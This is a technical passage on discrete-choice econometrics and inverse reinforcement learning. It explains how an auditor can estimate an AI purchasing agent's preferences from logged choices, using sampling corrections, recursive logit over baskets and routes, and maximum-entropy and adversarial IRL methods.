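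2. Draw some of the other options by a random rule with known probabilities. Together with i, they form the sampled set S.
3. For every option j in S, work out π(S|j), the probability that the rule would have produced this same set if the agent had chosen j. Add the logarithm of π(S|j) to the value of j.
4. Apply the logit formula to the options in S only.

Here π(S|j) describes the analyst's sampling and has nothing to do with the agent's policy, π(a|s). Leaving out the state and setting σ to 1, the formula in the last step is

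P(i|S) = exp(Q(i) + ln π(S|i)) / Σ exp(Q(j) + ln π(S|j)), summing over every option j in S.

The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all the logged choices and looks for the weights that maximize the product. The product is called a *pseudo-likelihood* because it uses the probability of each choice given the sampled set rather than the full option set.

*A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* (Dekker and Bansal, 2021) derives the formula above from Bayes' rule. The probability that the agent chooses j and the analyst then draws S is P(j) × π(S|j). Given S, the probability that the agent chose i is this product for i, divided by the sum of the products for all the options in S. Options outside S add nothing to the sum because S always includes the chosen option. Under a logit model, each P(j) equals exp(Q(j)) divided by the same sum over the full option set, so that sum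 cancels, which gives the formula.

If the logit model is right, the formula is therefore exact for the sampled set, and the estimated weights converge on the true ones as the log grows. The sampling rule must be able to produce S whichever option in S was chosen, so that π(S|j) is above zero for every j in S.

The correction often cancels as well. Suppose there are ten options, and the analyst keeps the chosen one and draws two of the other nine, with every pair equally likely. There are 36 possible pairs, so π(S|j) is 1/36 whichever option the agent chose. Adding the same number to every value leaves the logit probabilities unchanged, so the analyst can skip the third step. The correction does not cancel under another rule McFadden describes, in which the analyst sorts the options into classes and draws one from each class that does not contain the chosen option. The correction then depends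 on how many options are in each class.

### A house brand that the agent seems to avoid

Leaving out a correction that does not cancel can cause a very large error. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 items that the agent likes equally, and ten of them are house brand. The agent then buys house brand 1 per cent of the time. The analyst wants to estimate β, the extra value the agent places on house-brand items, and its true value is 0.

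For each choice, the analyst draws one comparison option, taking it from the house brand half the time because house-brand items are rare. In a log of 10,000 choices, the agent bought a house-brand item 100 times, and about 50 of these purchases are paired with an ordinary item. It bought an ordinary item 9,900 times, and about 4,950 of these purchases are paired with a house-brand item. The remaining pairs contain two items of the same type and provide no information about β.

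In the 5,000 mixed pairs, the agent chose the house brand 50 times, or 1 per cent. Without the correction, the logit model fits this rate only if exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1) = 0.01, so β = −ln 99, or about −4.6. The auditor would report that the agent avoids the house brand, choosing an otherwise equal item over it 99 times out of 100.

The correction returns the estimate of β to 0. If the agent chose the house-brand item in a mixed pair, the rule drew the particular ordinary item with probability 1/2 × 1/990. If the agent chose the ordinary item, the rule drew the particular house-brand item with probability 1/2 × 1/10. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by ln 99, and adding the logarithms to the values accounts for the whole imbalance. Drawing the comparison option with equal probability from all 999 remaining items would make the correction unnecessary, because it would give about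 99 mixed pairs in which the agent chose the house brand and about 99 in which it chose the ordinary item.

McFadden notes that an uncorrected estimate can still be usable if the model has a separate term for each class in the sampling rule. These terms absorb the error, so they don't reliably measure the agent's preferences. In this example, the weight on price would be sound, but the house-brand estimate would be meaningless. Without a house-brand term, the error would distort the weights on whatever other features distinguish those ten items. If they were cheap, the agent would appear to dislike low prices.

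### Which options to draw, and how many

When the agent likes all the options equally, one comparison option drawn with equal probability keeps about half of the information that the full list would provide about β, and nine keep about 90 per cent. Dekker and Bansal cite a much more cautious recommendation by other researchers, to use at least an eighth of the full option set and preferably a quarter. For 1,000 items, that would be at least 125 and preferably 250.

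Larger samples make sense when the agent concentrates on a few options, because most equal-probability draws then bring in items it would almost never buy. The analyst can instead draw likely choices more often, which is called *importance sampling*, and include the correction. Dekker and Bansal advise basing the drawing probabilities on earlier studies. If the probabilities depended on the weights being estimated, the analyst would have to draw a new sample every time the weights changed, losing much of the saving in computation. Dekker and Bansal also point out that the correction is easier to calculate when the rule draws each option independently or with replacement, although the sample size then varies from choice to choice.

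Guevara's use of past choices relies on the same theorem. He treats the earlier choices as draws that the agent makes from the consideration set with its own choice probabilities. The exact correction depends on these unknown probabilities, so he replaces them with the observed frequencies, and the correction then cancels. The replacement is accurate only when there are many earlier choices, so his proof requires their number to grow without limit. He also warns that researchers sometimes confuse not knowing which options the agent considered with having too many options to analyse. McFadden's method addresses the second problem and assumes that the agent considered the full list. If the agent saw only 20 search results and the analyst samples from the whole catalogue, ln π(S|j) does not correct for including options the agent never saw.

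McFadden's method removes the sum over the options at the current step, but if the agent looks ahead, each Q also contains the log-sum of the next option set. If the analyst computes that log-sum from 50 out of 1,000 equally good options, it comes out too low by ln 20, or 3.0. The error cancels between two actions that lead to equally large option sets, but not between adding an item and checking out, which leads to no further options. The analyst would therefore overestimate how attractive checking out is to the agent compared with adding an item. Multiplying the sampled sum by 20 before taking the logarithm corrects this. Splitting the choice into small steps can make sampling unnecessary.

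### When the odds depend on what was left out

The sum over all the options cancels in the derivation because, under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, options outside the sample S do not affect the odds between options inside it. Without this property, an analyst who uses a sample can misestimate the agent's preferences even with the right model of the agent.

Suppose a shop lists a pen once and one brand of paper twice. The agent likes the pen and the paper equally and treats the two paper listings as one product, so it buys the pen half the time and each paper listing a quarter of the time. The analyst knows this and uses a model that accounts for the duplicates. With all three listings, the model correctly estimates that the agent values the pen and the paper equally.

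The analyst now draws one comparison option per choice, with equal probability. In the pairs that include the pen, the agent chose the pen two times out of three. Each of these pairs contains only one paper listing, so the model predicts an even split if the two products are equally good. The analyst therefore concludes that the pen is worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than the paper. The sample does not show that the duplicate listing took half of the paper's sales.

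Guevara and Ben-Akiva extend McFadden's method to models that allow for similar options, such as neighbouring dwellings. Dekker and Bansal explain that these models need a second correction in addition to McFadden's, because a sample does not properly represent the log-sums inside the model.

Pooling the logs of several agents causes a related problem. If each agent follows a logit model with its own weights, their combined choices generally do not follow a logit model. When there are enough data, the simplest solution is to estimate each agent separately. Dekker and Bansal show that a Bayesian analysis which estimates every individual's weights directly also avoids the extra correction, as long as ln π(S|j) cancels under the sampling rule.

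### Compressing the data

Another approach keeps some information about every option and does not assume a logit model. *Random Projection Estimation of Discrete-Choice Models with Large Choice Sets* (Chiong and Shum, 2016) uses the share of buyers who chose each option in several markets that offer the same options with different attributes. For an AI agent, a "market" could be a batch of repeated runs at one set of prices.

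If an option becomes more valuable between two markets, one would expect its share to rise. This need not hold for each option separately, but it does hold on the whole. Let u₁ and u₂ be the lists of the options' values in the two markets, and p₁ and p₂ the lists of their shares. Then

(u₂ − u₁) · (p₂ − p₁) ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists option by option and adding up the results. Similar inequalities apply to cycles of three or more markets, and the general property is called *cyclic monotonicity*. The noise can have any distribution, and it can be correlated between options, so duplicate listings are no problem. Its distribution does have to be the same in every market and independent of the recorded attributes. The analyst looks for the attribute weights that violate the inequalities least.

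With 5,000 options, each list has 5,000 entries. Chiong and Shum shorten the lists by *random projection*, which replaces the 5,000 entries with, say, 100 new ones. Each new entry is a scaled sum of original entries with random plus and minus signs. In the sparse version, about 98.6 per cent of the original entries are left out of each sum. The analyst applies the same random sums to the attributes and the shares.

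An entry in the shortened list no longer corresponds to any one option, but the squared distance between two lists stays the same on average. The variance of the error in that distance is inversely proportional to the number of entries in the shortened list. Preserving squared distances is sufficient because the analyst can rewrite the inequalities using only squared distances between lists. Methods that compare one option directly with another cannot use this approach.

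In simulations with 30 markets and two attributes, Chiong and Shum expressed the relative weight of the two attributes as an angle, with a true value of 2.356 radians. They used random projection to compress 5,000 options to 100 entries, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates averaged 2.377 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.305. A version of the projection that needs less computation did about as well.

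An auditor should not take a single answer from compressed data as a sign that the data determine the weights. Before compression, the same data were consistent with every angle from 1.20 to 3.59, a range in which either weight could be positive or negative. Compression usually gave a single answer because the added error left no angle that satisfied all the inequalities, so the procedure returned the one with the smallest violations. The average answer was still close to the truth.

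Chiong and Shum also used soft drink sales records from 11 supermarkets in Chicago, divided into 15 two-week periods. Shoppers could choose among 3,059 combinations of store and product, which they compressed to 300 entries. Over 100 random projections, the median and the middle half of the price coefficients were negative, as expected, in all four versions of the model. Other results were unstable. For example, the median estimate for how price sensitivity differed in cheaper stores was 0.48, but the middle half of the estimates ran from −0.70 to 0.81. An auditor who used only one projection could have reported either sign, so it is important to repeat the compression and report the spread.

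The method suits an auditor who can run an agent many times at each of several price levels. It is harder to apply to ordinary logs, in which an agent may never face the same options twice. It also does not account for options the agent never saw. If a shop sorts its results by price and the agent reads only the first page, a price change alters which products the agent sees. This breaks the assumption that the noise is independent of the attributes. The method estimates only the relative sizes of the weights and leaves the distribution of the noise open, so an auditor who wants to predict how often the agent will buy something at new prices must assume a distribution.

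## Splitting one huge choice into small ones

Sampling makes a huge option set manageable by leaving out most of the options, but transport researchers found a way to keep them all without listing any. A driver crossing even a small town has more routes than anyone can list, and for a long time researchers estimated logit models on samples of routes. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) note in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* that researchers could estimate such a model correctly but did not know how to predict with it.

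*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) treats a route as a series of choices at junctions. Its model, *recursive logit*, gives each route the same probability as a logit model over all possible routes. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) describes the task as an inverse shortest path problem, in which the analyst infers the cost of each road from the routes people took, rather than using known costs to find the best route. The same method works for an agent's baskets.

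### How the values cancel

At each junction s, the driver makes a logit choice among the outgoing links. Link a has a reward r(s,a), usually negative because driving takes time, and leads to a known next junction s'. V(s) is the value of going on from s to the destination d, where V(d) = 0, and the discount factor γ is 1. The probability of taking a link is then

π(a|s) = exp([r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)]/σ).

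Take a route of three links that starts at s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂. Multiplying its three step probabilities adds up the exponents:

[r₀ + V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [r₁ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [r₂ + V(d) − V(s₂)], all divided by σ.

V(s₁) and V(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and V(d) is zero. This leaves

P(route) = exp([r₀ + r₁ + r₂ − V(s₀)]/σ).

V(s₀) is the same for every route from s₀ to d. Since the probabilities of these routes add up to 1, exp(V(s₀)/σ) must equal the sum of exp(total reward/σ) over all of them. This sum is the denominator in a logit model over routes, and the analyst gets it from V(s₀) alone.

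To find that number, let z(s) = exp(V(s)/σ). The soft Bellman equation then becomes

z(s) = Σ exp(r(s,a)/σ) z(s'), with z(d) = 1.

Each state has one equation, which is linear in z. In matrix form, the equations are z = Mz + b, where M holds the terms exp(r(s,a)/σ) and b is 1 for the destination and 0 elsewhere. The solution is z = (I − M)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. Mai and colleagues' test network, in the Swedish town of Borlänge, has 7,459 links, and a computer can easily solve a system of that size.

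### When the network has loops

A driver can circle a block any number of times, so a network with loops has infinitely many routes. The equations have a meaningful solution only if the weights of all these routes add up to a finite number. The usual condition is that the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1.

Suppose an agent can either check out for a reward of 0 or run a search that has a reward of −c and returns it to the same state. With σ = 1, z = 1 + e^(−c) z, which has a positive solution for any c above zero. If the agent can choose among 40 such searches, z = 1 + 40e^(−c) z, and a positive solution requires c to be greater than ln 40, or about 3.7. With c = 1, the equation gives z = −0.07, which is impossible because z is an exponential. An analyst should therefore check that every z is positive, especially because an estimation program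 may try unsuitable weights before it finds good ones. Mai and colleagues describe the condition as a balance between the number of paths and the size of the rewards, and note that sufficiently negative rewards always satisfy it.

The problem can stop estimation entirely. In *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025) tried recursive logit on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 links, and it failed in all four of their set-ups. The test was harsh because their simulated drivers gained from travel time, so some links could have positive rewards.

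### From 760,099 baskets to 231 states

*Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (Tran and Mai, 2023) applies recursive logit to choices of several items at once. For the purchasing agent, the analyst puts the 40 catalogue items in any fixed order and models a basket as a sequence of decisions to take or skip each item. Every basket then corresponds to exactly one path. A basket's reward is the sum of its items' rewards, each measured relative to leaving that item out.

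The analyst only has to track k, the number of items they have considered, and c, the number they have taken. k determines which items are still to come, and c determines how much room is left. Which items they have taken doesn't matter, because nothing that happens later changes those items' rewards.

After 0 to 4 items, there are 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 possible states. From the fifth item to the fortieth, c can be anything from 0 to 5, which adds 36 × 6 = 216 states, for a total of 231. By the same count, a catalogue of 1,000 items has 5,991 states, compared with more than 8 trillion baskets.

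The calculation runs backwards from the end of the catalogue. A finished order has z = 1, whether the catalogue has run out or the basket is full. A full basket must end the order at once. If the analyst also let it skip through the remaining items, the calculation would count it more than once. For every other state,

z(k,c) = z(k+1,c) + exp(r/σ) z(k+1,c+1),

where r is the reward of item k+1. The first term covers skipping the item and the second covers taking it.

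Suppose the last two items are toner, with a reward of −0.5, and a stapler, with a reward of −1, and let σ = 1. The analyst has considered 38 items and taken four. If they skip the toner, they can still take or leave the stapler, so z(39,4) = 1 + e^(−1) = 1.368. If they take the toner, the basket is full and z(39,5) = 1. Therefore

z(38,4) = 1.368 + e^(−0.5) × 1 = 1.368 + 0.607 = 1.974.

The probability of taking the toner is 0.607/1.974, or 30.7 per cent. With only three items in the basket, it would be 37.8 per cent, because taking the toner would still leave room for the stapler.

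The whole calculation needs 190 such steps, since the other 41 states are finished orders. A simple way to check the program is to set all the rewards to zero. Each basket then has a weight of 1, so z(0,0) should equal 760,099.

The log-probability of an observed basket is its total reward divided by σ, minus ln z(0,0), so the analyst can test different attribute weights by rerunning the backward calculation. Tran and Mai prove that if rewards are linear in the weights, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. In their simulations, there were about a quadrillion possible baskets of up to 30 items from a catalogue of 50, and estimating the weights from 1,000 orders took about 1.5 seconds.

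They also used data on 100 books and 16,989 readers to compare their method with a logit model estimated on a sample of 4,886 baskets. Their method gave book ratings a weight of 0.777, while the logit model gave them −0.145, as if readers preferred badly rated books. They sampled baskets that appeared in the data and did not apply McFadden's correction. The result is therefore evidence against uncorrected sampling, but it doesn't show that their method would beat a logit model estimated on a corrected sample. When Tran and Mai compared baskets of a fixed size, the two sets of weights predicted almost equally well.

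Tran and Mai's other data set, from an online jewellery shop, did not record how many items each customer was willing to buy, so they inferred each limit from the size of the order. As a result, the outcome helps define the option set. An auditor can often avoid this problem by reading the limit in the agent's instructions.

### What the state has to remember

The reduction to 231 states works only if the items' rewards can be added up separately, so it fails when some items are worth more together. Suppose ink has a reward of 6 with a printer in the basket and −1 without one. When the analyst reaches the ink, they can't tell from k and c whether the printer is in the basket, so the state must also include this.

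The order of the items now affects the amount of computation but not the answer. If the printer is in the middle of the catalogue and the ink comes right after it, the analyst has to remember the printer for one step, and the total rises from 231 to 235 states. With the printer first and the ink last, it rises to 377. Putting related items next to each other therefore saves computation. But if any item could affect any other's value, no order will help, and the state has to record the whole basket.

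Even in route choice, most models add up simple rewards link by link. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) criticises them for missing nonlinear effects, the context of the trip and differences between travellers.

A spending limit also requires more memory, because the state must include the amount spent so far. With a $300 limit and prices in whole dollars, there are at most 231 × 301 = 69,531 states. This is still manageable, since Tran and Mai cite earlier work on networks of up to half a million nodes and links. Leaving out a limit that the agent obeys can distort the estimates. The limit keeps expensive baskets out of the data, and a model without it would fit their absence by putting too large a negative weight on price.

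Tran and colleagues developed this approach for routes. Their *constrained recursive logit* includes in the state how much of the limit the traveller has used. It assigns a value of minus infinity to any state over the limit, so the probability of reaching it is zero. In one example, four routes take 2, 2.5, 3 and 3 hours. Without a limit, their probabilities are 61.0, 22.4, 8.3 and 8.3 per cent. With a limit of 2.5 hours, the first two rise to 73.1 and 26.9 per cent and the others drop to zero. The odds between the first two remain 2.7 to 1 because the result is still a logit model, but only over the permitted routes.

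The limit can apply to energy, time or any other quantity that comes in discrete amounts. The amount used in a step may also be negative, as when an electric car recharges, but then the model has to check the limit at every step, since a route could exceed it midway and still finish below it. If every step uses a positive amount, the driver can't return to the same junction with the same total used. This removes the loops from the enlarged network, so the equations always have a solution. The constrained model worked in all four Sioux Falls set-ups.

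Because of the extra memory, the constrained model took about 50 times as much computation as the ordinary one on the Borlänge data, which has 1,832 trips, though it still ran in less than ten hours. It gave travel time a weight of −2.51, compared with −2.49, and fitted slightly better. The better fit is weak evidence for the constrained model, because Tran and colleagues set the limit at 106 links, the length of the longest trip in the data, and removing routes that nobody took raises the probability of all the others. They also used the trips held back for testing predictions to set this limit.

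### Baskets that overlap

Recursive logit has the independence of irrelevant alternatives property over whole paths, so overlapping routes cause the same problem as Debreu's second bus. Mai and colleagues give an example of three equally good routes. One starts with a left turn, and the other two start with a right turn and share almost their whole length. Baskets have the same problem, because the noise terms of two baskets that share four of their five items are as unrelated as those of two baskets with nothing in common.

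Fosgerau and colleagues originally corrected for overlapping routes by adding an attribute, link size, that adjusts their rewards. Mai and colleagues' *nested recursive logit* instead lets the noise scale σ differ between states. If σ is 1 at the first junction in their example and σ₂ where the two right-hand routes separate, the value of having two equal routes there is σ₂ ln 2 higher than that of having one, so the probability of turning left is 1/(1 + 2^σ₂). This probability rises towards one half as σ₂ shrinks, from 33.3 per cent when σ₂ = 1, as in ordinary recursive logit, to 41.4 per cent when σ₂ = 0.5 and 48.3 per cent when σ₂ = 0.1.

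The calculation is harder because each step now divides V by a different σ, so the intermediate values no longer cancel along a path and the equations for z are no longer linear. Mai and colleagues solve them by repeated substitution, starting from the ordinary recursive logit solution. They also make σ depend on a few attributes of each link, since estimating thousands of separate scales would be impossible. The nested model fitted the Borlänge data significantly better than the ordinary one and predicted held-out trips better. Adding link size improved the nested model further.

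Nested recursive logit has a serious drawback for an auditor, because the order in which the analyst goes through the catalogue now affects the results. In a three-item example from Tran and Mai, a basket containing only the first item has a probability of 28 per cent in one order and 10 per cent in the reverse order, even though the rewards and scales are the same.

The shape of the network can also change the estimates. Tran and Mai describe a second network, which jumps directly from one chosen item to the next instead of taking or skipping each in turn. Both networks give the same results with ordinary recursive logit, but they can differ with the nested version. In the book data, the nested model's estimated weight on ratings was −1.39 in the first network and 0.73 in the second, although the second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Both nested models fitted the data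 better than the ordinary one, so an auditor could improve the fit and still report the wrong sign.

Nested recursive logit also leaves the problem of duplicate listings within a single step unsolved, because all the options at that step share one σ. *Recursive Network MEV Model for Route Choice Analysis* (2015) introduces recursive network MEV models, which allow the noise terms of options at the same step to be correlated. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen instead model how travellers spread across a whole network, so that routes compete more strongly the more they overlap. Their model includes every route and can be estimated with linear regression alone.

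### Bookkeeping steps and real steps

The 231 states describe the analyst's calculation. An agent that submits its whole order in one call may never have gone through the catalogue item by item. The result still holds, because it is a logit model over finished baskets. In that case, V is part of the arithmetic, and setting γ to 1 does not imply that the agent looks ahead.

But if the agent actually decides on one item at a time, V represents how it values its later choices, and γ is an assumption about its behaviour. With γ below 1, the values along a path don't fully cancel, so (1 − γ)V(s) is subtracted from the total reward for every state s between the start and the end. Paths through states that offer valuable later choices are therefore less likely than their total rewards would suggest.

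For example, suppose the agent has room for one more item and decides first on the toner, then on the stapler. If it is completely short-sighted (γ = 0), it compares taking the toner only with skipping it, and ignores that the toner would leave no room in the basket for the stapler.

| How the agent decides | Neither | Toner | Stapler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among finished baskets | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
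| Short-sighted, toner first | 45.5% | 37.8% | 16.7% |
| Short-sighted, stapler first | 45.5% | 27.6% | 26.9% |

The rewards are −0.5 for toner and −1 for the stapler in all three rows. An analyst who assumes that the short-sighted agent chose among finished baskets will estimate the toner's reward as −0.19 when the toner comes first. This estimate is too high by ln 1.368, or about 0.31, which is the value of the stapler decision that the agent gives up by taking the toner. When the stapler comes first, the analyst will estimate the stapler's reward as −0.53 and conclude that the agent likes the two items about equally.

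The error can be much larger when an early purchase makes a later one worthwhile. In the earlier example, the lamp gave a reward of 5 followed by 1, and the printer gave 2 followed by 6. With σ = 1 and no discounting, an agent that chooses between the complete pairs takes the printer and ink 88 per cent of the time. A short-sighted agent compares only 5 with 2 and takes the printer 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed that this agent was comparing complete pairs would conclude that the printer and ink are worth 3 less than the lamp and what follows it, when they are worth 2 more.

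The analyst's bookkeeping steps and an agent's real steps can give different results even if the agent looks ahead perfectly. The analyst's network has one path to each basket. An agent that adds items in any order can fill the same five-item basket in 120 ways, and all 120 paths count if it makes a fresh noisy choice at each step. With all rewards at zero, five-item baskets make up 86.6 per cent of choices when each basket has one path and 97.2 per cent when every order counts. The analyst can still use the 231 states when every order counts, by replacing the final value of 1 with the number of possible orders, which is 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 or 120 for baskets of zero to five items.

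A log with five separate "add to basket" calls doesn't show which case applies, because the agent may have chosen the whole basket in its reasoning before making any of the calls. *Modeling Route Choice with Real-Time Information* (2020) compares similar possibilities for drivers. In its *non-recursive* model, the driver chooses a complete plan at the start, including what to do if traffic conditions change, and then follows it. Several plans can produce the same trip, so the analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the plans that fit the trip. A shopping agent may likewise plan to buy another brand of paper if its first choice is out of stock, or plan to go without. If the first choice is in stock, both plans leave the same record of purchases.

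## Fitting a reward function to recorded trajectories

After deciding which steps to model and which options were available at each, the analyst estimates the weights on the reward's features, such as price and rating. Most methods find the weights that maximise the *likelihood*, the product of the probabilities the model gives to the logged choices.

The value function makes fitting difficult because changing one weight can change the value of every state in the task. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain these values.

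### Solving the task again for every trial

Rust's original method, *nested fixed point*, uses two loops. The outer loop picks a set of weights. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those weights and returns the likelihood, which the outer loop uses to pick the next set. *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling* (Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan, 2022) describes Rust's first application, in which Harold Zurcher decides when to replace bus engines. A new engine is a large expense today, but an old one costs more to maintain with every mile.

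The analyst needs a complete list of states, the probability of each next state after each action, and usually an assumed discount factor. Solving the equation by repeated substitution is slow when γ is close to 1, so analysts often use Newton's method. This takes only a few rounds, but Rawat and Rust note that the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. Each round takes about 12 million operations with 231 states, and about 336 trillion with the 69,531 states needed to track a $300 spending limit. The analyst has to repeat the whole calculation for every trial set of weights. The basket model needs only a single backward pass to get all the values, because its network has no loops.

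Su and Judd proposed varying the weights and the values together, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint, and reported that this was much faster. Rawat and Rust attribute most of that advantage to the slow inner loop used in the comparison. They say the two approaches take about the same time when the inner loop uses Newton's method. Rust has a stake in this comparison.

### Reading values from choice frequencies

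In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the task repeatedly. The agent's behaviour already reflects the values of later states, so an analyst can work backwards from how often it takes each action. Rearranging the link between choice probabilities and advantages gives

V(s) = Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s),

which holds for every action in a state. If the analyst knows Q for one of them, its frequency is enough to find V. This requires an *anchor action*, whose reward the analyst assumes to be known.

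In the earlier tree, action A ended the task, and action B led to three final options. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the rewards, except that one of the final options is worth 0. With γ and σ equal to 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. After B, the agent takes the anchor 15.5 per cent of the time. Nothing follows it, so its Q is 0 and the value of reaching this step is −ln 0.155 = 1.862.
2. The agent takes each of the other two final options 42.2 per cent of the time. The log-odds against the anchor are ln(42.2/15.5) = 1, so each has a reward of 1.
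3. At the start, the agent takes B 70.3 per cent of the time and A 29.7 per cent. The log-odds of B over A are 0.862.
4. These log-odds must equal r(B) + 1.862 − r(A). The immediate reward of B is therefore 1 below that of A, which is correct.

The value 1.862 is the log-sum from the earlier calculation, but this time the analyst found it without knowing the other rewards. Its accuracy depends on the assumption that the anchor is worth 0.

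The frequencies also have to be accurate. In a log of 200 runs, about 141 would go through B, and only about 22 of those would end with the anchor. The standard error of the difference between r(A) and r(B) would be about 0.25. If the reward of one of the more popular final options were known, anchoring on that option instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.18. If the agent never chose the anchor, the formula would require the logarithm of zero and give no usable answer.

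For a purchasing agent, checking out is a convenient anchor because it ends the task. If its reward is 0, the value of any state is −σ times the logarithm of how often the agent checks out there. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, note that such actions can let the analyst avoid simulating future steps. Suppose the agent checks out 5 per cent of the time after adding a printer and 20 per cent of the time after adding a lamp. The continuation values are 3.00σ and 1.61σ, and the analyst has to subtract the difference of 1.39σ before comparing the two items' own rewards.

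The same idea works when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The analyst first estimates the policy from the log, then computes the expected total of each feature after each action, such as how much the agent will go on to spend. These totals become the attributes in an ordinary logit model, with the expected later noise terms added as a known correction. In the tree, let the final payment be the only feature, with an unknown weight w. The expected payment is 1 after A and 0.845 after B, and the later noise terms after B are worth 1.017. The observed log-odds then give

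0.845w + 1.017 − w = 0.862,

so w = 1. For K features, the analyst solves K + 1 systems of linear equations once, before the search for weights begins.

### Improving a poor first estimate

Errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights. Aguirregabiria and Mira's *nested pseudo-likelihood* (2002) reduces this problem by repeating the estimation. The analyst computes a new policy from the estimated weights, computes new values from that policy, and estimates the weights again.

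Suppose the log for the tree shows only whether the agent took A or B. The analyst has no frequencies for the final options after B, so guesses that each has a probability of one third. The expected payment is then 0.667 and the noise correction is ln 3, or 1.099, which gives w = 0.71. With this weight, the model predicts that after B the agent takes the option worth 0 only 19.7 per cent of the time. Recomputing the values with the new probabilities gives w = 0.97, and another round gives 1.00.

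The estimate improves quickly because the agent's policy is already optimal under the model, so a small error in the policy hardly changes the value of following it. According to Rawat and Rust, first-stage noise therefore does not affect the precision of the weights in large samples. If the rounds converge, they produce the same estimate as nested fixed point applied to the choice probabilities, usually with less computation. But they may not converge, and a small log can still give a poor starting estimate.

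### Matching the totals in the log

Machine-learning researchers derived much the same estimator in a different way. Ziebart and colleagues looked for a policy that produces the same average feature totals as the log. Many policies do, so their *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* picks the one with the most entropy, which adds as little structure as possible beyond matching those totals. The solution is the soft Bellman policy, and the weights measure how strongly each feature total constrains it.

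The algorithm starts with any weights and works backwards through the task to compute the policy. It then works forwards to find the average feature totals that policy would produce, and compares them with the logged averages. In the tree, the average logged payment is 0.891. With a weight of 0, all four paths are equally likely and the average is 0.75, so the weight has to rise. A weight of 2 gives 0.957, which is too high, and a weight of 1 matches the logged average.

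The gap between the logged and predicted totals is also the slope of the likelihood, so matching the totals and maximising the likelihood give the same weights here. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that this always holds when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, the two methods give the same weights with unlimited data but can differ on a finite log. If toner happened to be out of stock unusually often, the logged totals would reflect that bad luck, whereas the likelihood depends only on what the agent did in the states it reached. The likelihood may also have false solutions where a search could get stuck, but the matching problem has none.

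For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, so halving the error takes about four times as many. This holds even if no set of weights describes the agent perfectly, in which case the estimate approaches the best available approximation. Their measure of error gives little importance to combinations of weights that hardly affect behaviour, so a small error doesn't guarantee that every weight is accurate.

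The earliest version of the method, from 2008, included the randomness of the environment in the entropy. Rawat and Rust say this biases the model towards risky actions, so an auditor should be careful with that version. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

### Two hundred million road segments

The backward and forward passes require a lot of computation in a large task, because the analyst repeats them every time the weights change. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of how large a task the approach can handle. The study used 110 million trips and 360 million parameters, and covered a road network of 200 million states.

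To make this possible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each (*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Google Research). No region could be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the calculation has to include all reasonable routes between the start and end of a trip. They also merged road segments that offered only one way forward, and started the backward pass from the value of the best route instead of from scratch.

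Their main algorithm assumes that a traveller chooses with some randomness for a fixed number of steps and then follows the best route to the destination. Finding the best route takes little computation, so using fewer random steps reduces the total. The algorithm becomes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the number of random steps is unlimited, and the Bayesian method that treats randomness as error when there is only one.

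The improvements of 16 per cent for driving and 24 per cent for two-wheelers are relative increases in the share of trips for which the model's route exactly matched the traveller's. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8 per cent with a hand-designed reward to 49.6 per cent, so the model's route still differed from the traveller's on about half of trips.

In a smaller test on selected cities, the choice of reward function mattered more than the choice among probabilistic algorithms. With the richest reward, three probabilistic algorithms matched between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of driving routes. With the researchers' own algorithm, replacing the richest reward with a simple linear one lowered the match rate from 50.3 to 45.5 per cent. Another linear reward matched 49.3 per cent of routes but assigned far lower probabilities to the routes people took. An auditor who wants to predict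 how often an agent will do something should therefore check the model's probabilities as well as its top prediction.

The researchers studied human drivers and recorded their trips while the navigation app was running, so some drivers presumably followed its suggestions. Roads are also an easier setting than most agent tasks, because the map shows where every turn leads and a junction usually offers fewer than ten ways on. The study shows that the computation can handle enormous tasks, but it provides no evidence that the method recovers a language model's preferences.

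### Comparing logged runs with simulated ones

*Adversarial* methods replace the forward calculation with simulation. The analyst runs a stand-in policy in a simulated version of the task and trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the policy's steps from those in the log. The analyst then trains the policy to make its steps harder to distinguish, and repeats both stages until the discriminator does little better than chance. This requires a working simulator but no table of transition probabilities, and the stand-in policy can be a small network that takes much less compute to run than the agent.

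In the simplest version, the discriminator's score mixes the agent's reward with facts about the environment, so it is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' version splits the score for a step from s to s' into

g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g should capture the reward, and h should capture the value of being in a state. Rawat and Rust point out that when rewards depend on actions, a change in g can offset a change in h, so the split between them is not unique.

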